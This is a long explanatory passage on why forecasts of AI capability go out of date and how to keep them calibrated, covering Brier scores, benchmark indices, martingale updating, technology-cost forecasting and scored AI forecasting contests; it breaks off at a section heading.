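# Why forecasts of AI capability go out of date within months, and how to keep judgements about AI calibrated

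## What a forecast of AI capability consists of and how it becomes outdated

A forecast of AI capability states what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, and with what confidence. Governments, companies and researchers all plan around such forecasts. But AI changes faster than most people can write about it, so even a careful description of what the systems can or cannot do may be false by the time somebody reads it.

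The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete economically valuable online projects from beginning to end, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025, when the test came out, to 16.1% in July 2026. (The higher figure belongs to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, the company that Clark co-founded.) Someone who relied in July 2026 on an accurate report from the previous October would have underestimated the best success rate by a factor of more than six.

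### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that people can check has five parts. Somebody forecasting the index in October 2025 would have needed to say more than "AI will get much better at freelance work", because almost nothing that happened afterwards could have shown that to be wrong.

A forecast of AI capability names a quantity, in this example the highest success rate of any AI system on the Remote Labor Index. It includes a baseline, which is the best value known when the forecast was made (2.5%), and a date, say 31 July 2026. It gives either the probability of an event ("a 25% chance that the best score exceeds 10%") or a range with a probability attached ("80% likely to lie between 3% and 14%"), which forecasters call a prediction interval. It also has a resolution rule, which states who settles the question and on what evidence. The rule might be to use the highest score that the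 index's makers have published by that date.

A good deal of trouble starts with the resolution rule, even though it looks like a formality. The rule has to settle whether a score counts if only the company that built the model has reported it, and whether a corrected version of the test counts. Sometimes the thing being forecast ceases to exist. One question in a 2025 forecasting survey by the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would raise its rating of the persuasion risk from its models from medium to high. OpenAI dropped the category that April, and the question ended without an answer, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

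### Calibration and the Brier score

In the invented example, the best score was 16.1%. The forecaster had given only a 25% chance to a score above 10%, and 16.1% also falls outside the forecaster's 80% interval. This result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 25% chance happen one time in four, and a sound 80% interval misses one time in five. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, which can be tested for calibration by checking, for example, whether about 70% of the things called 70% likely happen.

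The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a set of probabilities into a single number. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25.

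If seven out of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 70% every time scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. One who says 90% every time scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time, because of overconfidence. Forecasters who are equally well calibrated can still score differently. Suppose a third forecaster says 100% for five of the questions, all of which turn out "yes", and 40% for the other five, of which two do. She is as perfectly calibrated as the forecaster who said 70% throughout, but she scores 0.12 because she could tell which questions were more likely to turn out "yes".

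Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event. She controls only the first term, the squared gap between her forecast and the true chance, so she does best by stating her actual belief. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

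A similar check works for prediction intervals. If a forecaster issues ten 80% intervals and only five contain the outcome, the chance of doing that badly by bad luck is about 3%, provided that the questions are independent. Questions about AI rarely are, because one unexpected advance in training lifts scores on coding, mathematics and computer use together. Ten misses in one year may therefore amount to a single mistake counted ten times. The record is also short, which makes it hard for anyone to establish that they are well calibrated about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

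### What the numbers measure

Most forecasts of AI capability are about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually as a percentage. It is saturated, and no longer useful, once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, saturated faster. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% on a second version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the model of that name.

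A time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

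The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round saturation by combining more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model. It borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

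The formula also shows why a nearly saturated benchmark measures capability poorly. The slope of the curve at a score P is α × P × (1 − P), which is 0.25α at 50% and under 0.05α at 95%. The same small error in the measured score therefore produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* finds the same pattern in a toy model, where one result gives an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4. Both calculations assume equal noise at every score, which is not quite true near the top, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

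A single score per model hides some of the variation in its ability across tasks, so the model with the highest score may not be the best at a particular task. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

### How fast new models arrive

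GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the ECI for 352 days. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. The count treats any increase as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and a stricter rule would moderately lengthen some of these leads. Even so, a forecast written in January and published in April will usually predate at least one new leader.

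Records come at an uneven pace, and many new models don't set one. Epoch AI's list of scored models includes twelve released in July 2026, none of which took the lead. In Epoch's table from the start of September, the latest model to set a record was still Claude Fable 5, released nearly three months earlier, on 9 June. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead in September. OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

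### Five ways a forecast becomes outdated

An outdated forecast is one whose stated probabilities its author would no longer give, because of what people have learned since. New models are the obvious cause, but there are others:

1. The baseline was already old. The AI Digest survey, for instance, supplied a revenue figure that was months behind.
2. A new model arrived. Fable 5's 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index was nearly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only twelve days earlier.
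3. The rate of progress changed. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.
4. The measure was revised or saturated. Afterwards the same words refer to a different number, or to a number that can hardly move.
5. The question no longer captures what people meant by it. A model can match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, and still be unable to run a research project.

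A change in the rate of progress makes a forecast more wrong than a single new model does, because the error keeps growing. The best ECI score in April 2024 was about 128. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 144 two years later, though this is hindsight, since the index didn't exist in April 2024. The best score passed 144 within a year and was about 162 in April 2026. Epoch's estimate of the earlier rate rests partly on sparse data from before 2023, so the size of the change is less certain than the fact that it happened.

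Revisions are easy to overlook because the models stay the same. In Epoch's July 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.00. In the September table, Fable 5 is ahead, with 162.48 against 161.71. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which shifts old scores slightly, and here the shift reversed the order. A question about whether an Anthropic model would top the index at the end of June therefore resolves "no" under the July table and "yes" under the September one. METR's revisions of its time-horizon series cause the same problem. A resolution rule that names the edition as well as the index would prevent this.

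Forecasters can prevent some of this. Checking the baseline on the day of writing takes a few minutes. A forecaster who knows that the lead changes every couple of months can build the next few releases into the estimate, so that a release of about the expected size doesn't change it. Forecasters can't look up a future change in the rate of progress, so their only protection against one is a wider interval. A question that no longer serves its purpose needs replacing, because adjusting the probability won't fix it.

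### Outdated forecasts, bad forecasts and effects in the world

A forecast is bad if the evidence did not support it when it was made. Many outdated forecasts were never bad. The 25% chance of a score above 10% on the Remote Labor Index may have been reasonable in October 2025. Suppose that by June 2026 new results had raised the right figure to 75%. Repeating the old number would then have been a mistake, adding (0.25 − 0.75)² = 0.25 to the expected Brier score, as much as the entire score of someone who always says 50%. A forecast can also come true by luck, in which case the forecaster deserves little credit for the reasoning.

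Forecasts of benchmark scores also differ from forecasts of effects in the world, though people often confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, and attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to their not saying which they mean. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI, a result that could not have been inferred from even a correct forecast of the index.

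However, effects can change while scores barely move, because they depend on price, law and what firms choose to buy. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost. A forecast of how many firms would find the model worth paying for would need a new baseline, even though a September forecast of its score might still be close.

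## How beliefs should change over time and how fast forecast errors grow

Someone who follows AI closely will revise her forecasts often. Probability theory limits how she can expect her beliefs to change, though it can't be used to predict what the next model will do. Other people can use those limits to check her revisions. She should base the width of her prediction intervals on evidence, most of which comes from technologies with longer records than AI.

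### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some event at 40%, and a new AI model is due next week. She doesn't know what the model will be able to do, but she can list the possibilities and estimate what probability she would give the event in each case. If the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, comes to 55%, it contradicts her 40% forecast. She should change the forecast to 55% now, because the average uses only what she already knows.

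In symbols, p(t) is her probability at time t, and E is the average over her possible futures, given everything she knows at time t:

E[p(t+1)] = p(t)

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. In practice, a forecaster who has underestimated the last four models and expects to underestimate the fifth should raise her estimate now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the rule to estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He had noticed that many people became more worried after trying GPT-4, though they could have predicted that models would improve. In his example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then three years from release, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 ×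 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today because the danger feels remote, she is ignoring a change of mind that she thinks is likely.

An inconsistency like this can cost money. Suppose she believes today that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would mean only a 20% risk. She then agrees that, if the model does turn out that way, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. The model arrives, it frightens her, and her estimate goes to 50%. She now has to sell for $30 a ticket that she values at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet.)

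### Changes that a forecaster can foresee

The rule requires the average change to be zero, but one direction can be more likely than the other. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, and the two cancel out. In Carlsmith's extreme case, someone about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. She is 99% sure that her probability will rise to 100%, but she can't make that change in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

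Large revisions are also legitimate if they are rare enough. A rational forecaster never gives more than a 1/x chance that her probability will multiply by x. At 5%, she can give at most a 10% chance that she will ever reach 50%. A larger chance would push the average of her possible future estimates above 5%, because the other estimates can't fall below zero to compensate. So when somebody jumps from 1% to 20% after a model release, either they had given at most a one in twenty chance to such a surprising release, or the 1% was wrong all along. Carlsmith, who had more than doubled his own published estimate of 5%, thinks that in such cases people should say "oops" and change their estimate. Keeping the new number low to stay consistent with a bad old one prolongs the mistake.

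Repeated swings in a belief are harder to justify. One reader of Carlsmith's essay considered a person who expects their probability estimate to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can be at most 2/3 likely and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of the whole sequence is less than half a percent.

Deadlines produce the most common kind of foreseeable change in a forecast. Suppose a question asks whether some AI capability will appear within twelve months, and the forecaster thinks it has a 5% chance of appearing in any given month if it hasn't yet. Her probability starts at 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If six months pass without the event, it should fall to 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%. She should not have started at 26.5%, because there was also a 26.5% chance that the event would happen in those six months and raise her probability to 100%. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.265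 × 100% + 0.735 × 26.5% = 46%, which is where she started. If she forgets to update her forecast and it stays at 46% after six months, it implies a monthly chance of nearly 10% instead of 5%.

Some estimates should usually rise before they fall. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will say so. The passenger therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate of the risk to 10%, even though she expects to survive. A person who thinks advanced AI likely and a disaster unlikely may be in the same position, and can reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried as the technology arrives. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two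 percentage points, so the passenger would be overreacting if she raised her estimate to 50%.

The martingale property applies to a fixed event or a fixed quantity. The best score on a benchmark can rise year after year without violating it, as long as the forecast of the score on a given date doesn't drift predictably. A question about "the next twelve months" covers a new period each time somebody asks it, so its probability can also keep rising. The expected date of an event that hasn't happened should move later as time passes, because the earliest possible dates have passed without it.

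Even several revisions in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster is irrational. If progress has sped up but she is unsure whether it has, the evidence will tend to raise her forecast repeatedly until she is convinced. Another of Carlsmith's readers made this point about trends that change slowly. Before the evidence came in, the forecaster also had to allow for futures in which it lowered her forecast. In hindsight, we see only the history that happened, in which gradual learning and stubbornness can look alike.

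### How much movement is too much

They are easier to tell apart over many questions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

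The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from a to b, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

The martingale property means that b equals a on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for any period. When a yes/no question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement from start to resolution is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. This is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects if she never updates, so her expected movement equals the expected improvement in her score from updating.

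Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Someone estimating the chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to zero, and its movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and its movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

For a question that starts at 30%, expected movement is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The following table gives worked examples for three invented forecasters. Each answers many questions that start at 30%, and 30% of those questions turn out "yes".

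| How the forecaster behaves | Movement if "yes" | Movement if "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% until the outcome is known | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Swings to 60% and back twice, then learns the outcome | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Creeps to the correct answer in steps of 5 points | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The forecaster who swings moves almost three times as much as she should. Every time she reaches 60% she comes back, so she must be treating noise as information. The forecaster who creeps moves a tenth as much as she should. Her first step is always towards the right answer, so she had enough information to move all the way there at once and didn't use it. The forecaster who stays at 30% passes the test, although she learns nothing before the outcome. The test can therefore detect incoherent updating, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster knows much.

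A single path is weak evidence of excess movement. By a formula in the paper, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of movement above about 2.5, which would take 28 swings of 30 points each. The formula allows for the worst case, so the true threshold is probably lower. A single path can never prove that a forecaster moved too little. In the twelve-month example, if the event never happens, the probability falls from 46% to zero with total movement of about 0.02, against an initial uncertainty of 0.25. The forecaster still made no mistake, because the large jumps come in the histories where the event happens.

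The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only where total movement is at least 3, which would take about fifteen questions that start at 30%. They applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount, once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. Too much movement on average can hide too little movement in particular cases. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in experiments and market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference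 from Strong Signals*, 2021).

The test is harder to apply to AI, where questions are rarely independent. If the forecast is a number, such as a benchmark score, nobody can judge the revisions without also knowing how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster considered possible, because expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. A central estimate that goes from 10 to 60 and back may be absurd if that range was narrow and sensible if it was wide.

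### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond measured how wide such intervals need to be (*How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015). They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the cost records were short, often only 15 or 20 years long.

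Their model is a random walk with drift. If y(t) is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, negative if the cost is falling, and n(t) is a random shock. The important assumption is that shocks last. In a random walk, costs carry on from wherever an unusually bad year left them, so forecast errors accumulate. Someone who fits a straight line through the past usually assumes instead that costs will return to the line.

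To test the model, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past year in turn and pretended not to know what came next, a method called hindcasting. They estimated the drift from only the five most recent yearly changes, projected it up to twenty years ahead, and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They also derived how large the errors should be. If m is the number of yearly changes used, τ the number of years ahead, and K the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, then

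expected squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the second bracket comes from the shocks that will accumulate between now and the target date. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, so its squared effect grows with the square of the horizon. The factor in front allows for uncertainty about K and matters only when m is small.

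With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 1/5) = 2.4 for one year ahead and 2 × (5 + 25/5) = 20 for five years ahead. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of these values, so the five-year interval is √(20/2.4), or about 2.9, times as wide as the one-year interval. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) as a multiple of K.

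| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | Drift and K known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster with data on only five yearly changes would typically be off by about 26% one year ahead and by almost a factor of two five years ahead.

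The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon, so the forecast intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to runs of good and bad years. The model fitted well when they added a correlation between neighbouring years, but they had chosen the strength of that correlation to match the errors. A direct estimate from the individual series was much weaker, so the good fit supports their explanation less than it seems to.

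In the same study, forecast errors shrank as more history was used, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that could be tested properly, so old data were still useful. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though this bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Solar panels improved by about 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, with yearly shocks of 0.15, while DNA sequencing improved by 0.84 a year, with shocks of 0.83. Forecasts for a fast-moving field like AI should therefore have wide intervals even when the trend is real.

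The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which ones were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear power was among the thirteen they dropped, because its costs had gone up.

Knowing more about an industry may not improve forecasts much. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made so far. The forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

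### Official forecasts of solar power

Solar power is probably the best-known example of a technology whose growth experts repeatedly underestimated. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (Unearthed, 2017) reports that the outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, when it actually added 50. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, but others have described the same pattern. *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025) summarises a review of the outlooks since 1993, which concluded that even the most favourable scenarios had fallen far short.

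The IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest solar installations and then projected roughly constant additions from there, as Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Only the growth rate was wrong, and it was wrong year after year. The 2018 outlook repeated the error, with a central scenario in which additions declined to about 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2025 the agency expected almost 600 gigawatts of additions in that year alone. Anyone who had read a few of these outlooks could have predicted the direction of the next revision, which the martingale property rules out for a rational forecast.

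The IEA replies that these scenarios were never forecasts, and only worked out where existing policies would lead. That is a fair point, since governments did keep adding policies. A single miss can also be defended. If the agency's expected value for 2015 had been 5 gigawatts, it could still have given up to a 10% chance to 50 gigawatts, by the same 1/x limit that applies to probabilities. But these defences don't cover everything. Naam's *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)* found that solar power cost less than a quarter of what the IEA had forecast in 2010. It also cost less than half of what Naam himself had forecast in 2011, in the most optimistic projection he knew of. The IEA has had to raise explicit forecasts too. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reported that the agency's 2021 forecast of that year's wind and solar additions was nearly 40% above the one it had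 made a year earlier. The earlier forecast had assumed that the pandemic would do more damage than it did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated the growth of renewables and overestimated their cost.

Energy forecasters have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Farmer and Lafond also noted that a simple extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. This now looks far too high, because all renewables together generated about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost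 does.

More recently, the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025–30 by 5%, mostly because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). pv magazine also reports that the IEA's 2025 outlook has solar additions averaging 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, which is again roughly flat. The IEA may be repeating its past underestimates, or it may be right that the boom is levelling off. A forecaster who simply adds a correction for past underestimates assumes that the IEA is repeating them.

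### What may not carry over to AI

The record of AI progress is short, and frequent releases add little evidence about the rate of progress. In a random walk, the estimate of the drift (the average rate of change) depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. The 17 models that took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about how irregular progress is, but only 28 months of evidence about its rate. When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (τ = m), uncertainty about the rate contributes as much to the squared error as all the future shocks together. With three yearly changes, the formula gives no finite answer.

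Using older data is the obvious remedy, and it worked for the 53 technologies. In AI it may make forecasts worse, because Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A forecaster can use either a long record that may contain the wrong rate or a short one that leaves the rate uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's data also contained changes of trend, which added to their forecast errors, but they found these changes neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. It is not yet known whether that holds for AI.

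The measures are also less stable. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 1980 and 2010, but Farmer and Lafond had trouble with goods such as television sets, whose quality improved while their price fell. Benchmarks are more like television sets in this respect. A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The Epoch index and METR's time horizons have no such ceiling in principle, but their makers revise them, so forecasters have to allow for measurement errors as well as errors about the technology.

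The most serious difference may be that AI can help to develop better AI, whereas cheaper polystyrene does little to speed up research on polystyrene. The random walk assumes a constant drift, so if growing capability speeds up progress, forecasts based on the average of past years will repeatedly be too low. Farmer and Lafond note that when the drift varies, squared errors can grow even faster than the square of the horizon. They saw no sign of that in their own data, though they cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. AI progress could also slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, and forecasts based on past growth would then be too high. Until there is a longer record, a forecaster who extrapolates from a few years of AI progress should treat the widths in the table above as minimums.

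## Forecasting contests with scored results

People who enter a forecasting contest state probabilities or ranges in advance and accept a rule for settling each question. They can't say afterwards that they weren't forecasting, as the International Energy Agency could about its solar scenarios. Four contests on AI have produced enough results to examine in detail. All four began before 2025, and the models that settled them are mostly obsolete, so the results are evidence about forecasters and show very little about what AI can do today.

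### Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June every year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which a small group of computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The prize money was modest, at $5,000 per benchmark over the four years.

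| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results fell far outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought likely. According to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023), they considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely and didn't expect a score of about 52% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that their forecast for 2025 was so high. On the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, the errors were small and went in both directions. The score for video recognition was 75.3%, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%, and the score for resistance to images altered to fool the model was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

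The best published score on MATH was still about 7% until 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, when Google's Minerva paper raised it by more than 40 points. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The more serious mistake was therefore the narrow range, which gave almost no probability to such a large jump. Hypermind's interface may have contributed, since one participant recalled that it limited how wide a distribution people could enter.

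Ranking forecasters against each other can hide a failure of this kind. *Personal forecasting retrospective* is a first-hand account by a forecaster who missed badly on two of the 2022 questions but still finished 70th out of 146, slightly above average, because the rest of the crowd had missed badly too.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. If MATH scores had kept rising at their previous rate, they would have reached 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%. He also added up the likely effects of improvements that researchers could easily make, such as a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem, and got 71% again. He allowed a 12% chance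 of little progress, because a year could pass without a relevant paper. He then raised his median to 73% because the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was 74%.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median at that time | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Best score in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's 80% interval for the MATH score ran from 55% to 90%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he puts the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Metaculus did about as well, or a little better.

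Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, a month longer than Steinhardt. The result for MATH fell within their range, but the result for MMLU was again far outside it. Steinhardt had already noticed the mistake in July 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla had the highest MMLU score, but Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Using the better model for each subject would have raised the score by 6.7 points to 74.2%. The Hypermind median for a year later was therefore lower than the score two existing models could already have reached together.

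Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by AI experts from another tournament, superforecasters from that same tournament, and Hypermind. The middle of the ranking was provisional because the other tournament had asked about 2024, so he could only compare its forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus. He was also grading his own forecasts, and the ranking covered two questions. He checked the reasoning behind his forecasts too, and found that most of the gains on the MATH benchmark came from sources he had listed, though he had forgotten that new models would train on more data.

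The rules also nearly caused trouble. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's results then disagreed about whether scores obtained with such tools should count, a choice that changed the following year's baseline by almost 15 points.

### The Metaculus tournament on AI progress

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded Steinhardt's contest, had commissioned a broader tournament from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. Some questions were about benchmark scores, and others were about computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved clearly, and Prieto (2023),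 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked them for bias.

For each question, Prieto looked at where the outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. If the crowd had given a 30% chance to values up to and including the actual one, the outcome was at its 30th percentile. Over many questions, the outcomes of an unbiased and well-calibrated crowd should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If too many of them land at high percentiles, the crowd has expected too little progress. (Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which a lower number is better.)

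He found no evidence of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. It had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

Prieto was wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects lag behind. Several computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

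The crowd was not very accurate. About 70% of its forecasts did better than an even spread of probability over the possible range, which is easy to beat. Its average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead. When the crowd expected too much, it tended to be badly wrong. More outcomes fell below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas a calibrated crowd would see four times as many in the second range.

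Forecasts on other Metaculus questions don't show a general tendency to underestimate AI either. Prieto found no bias in the forecasts that top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts made on 34 resolved questions from an earlier series. A 2021 analysis of 64 questions, which he cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

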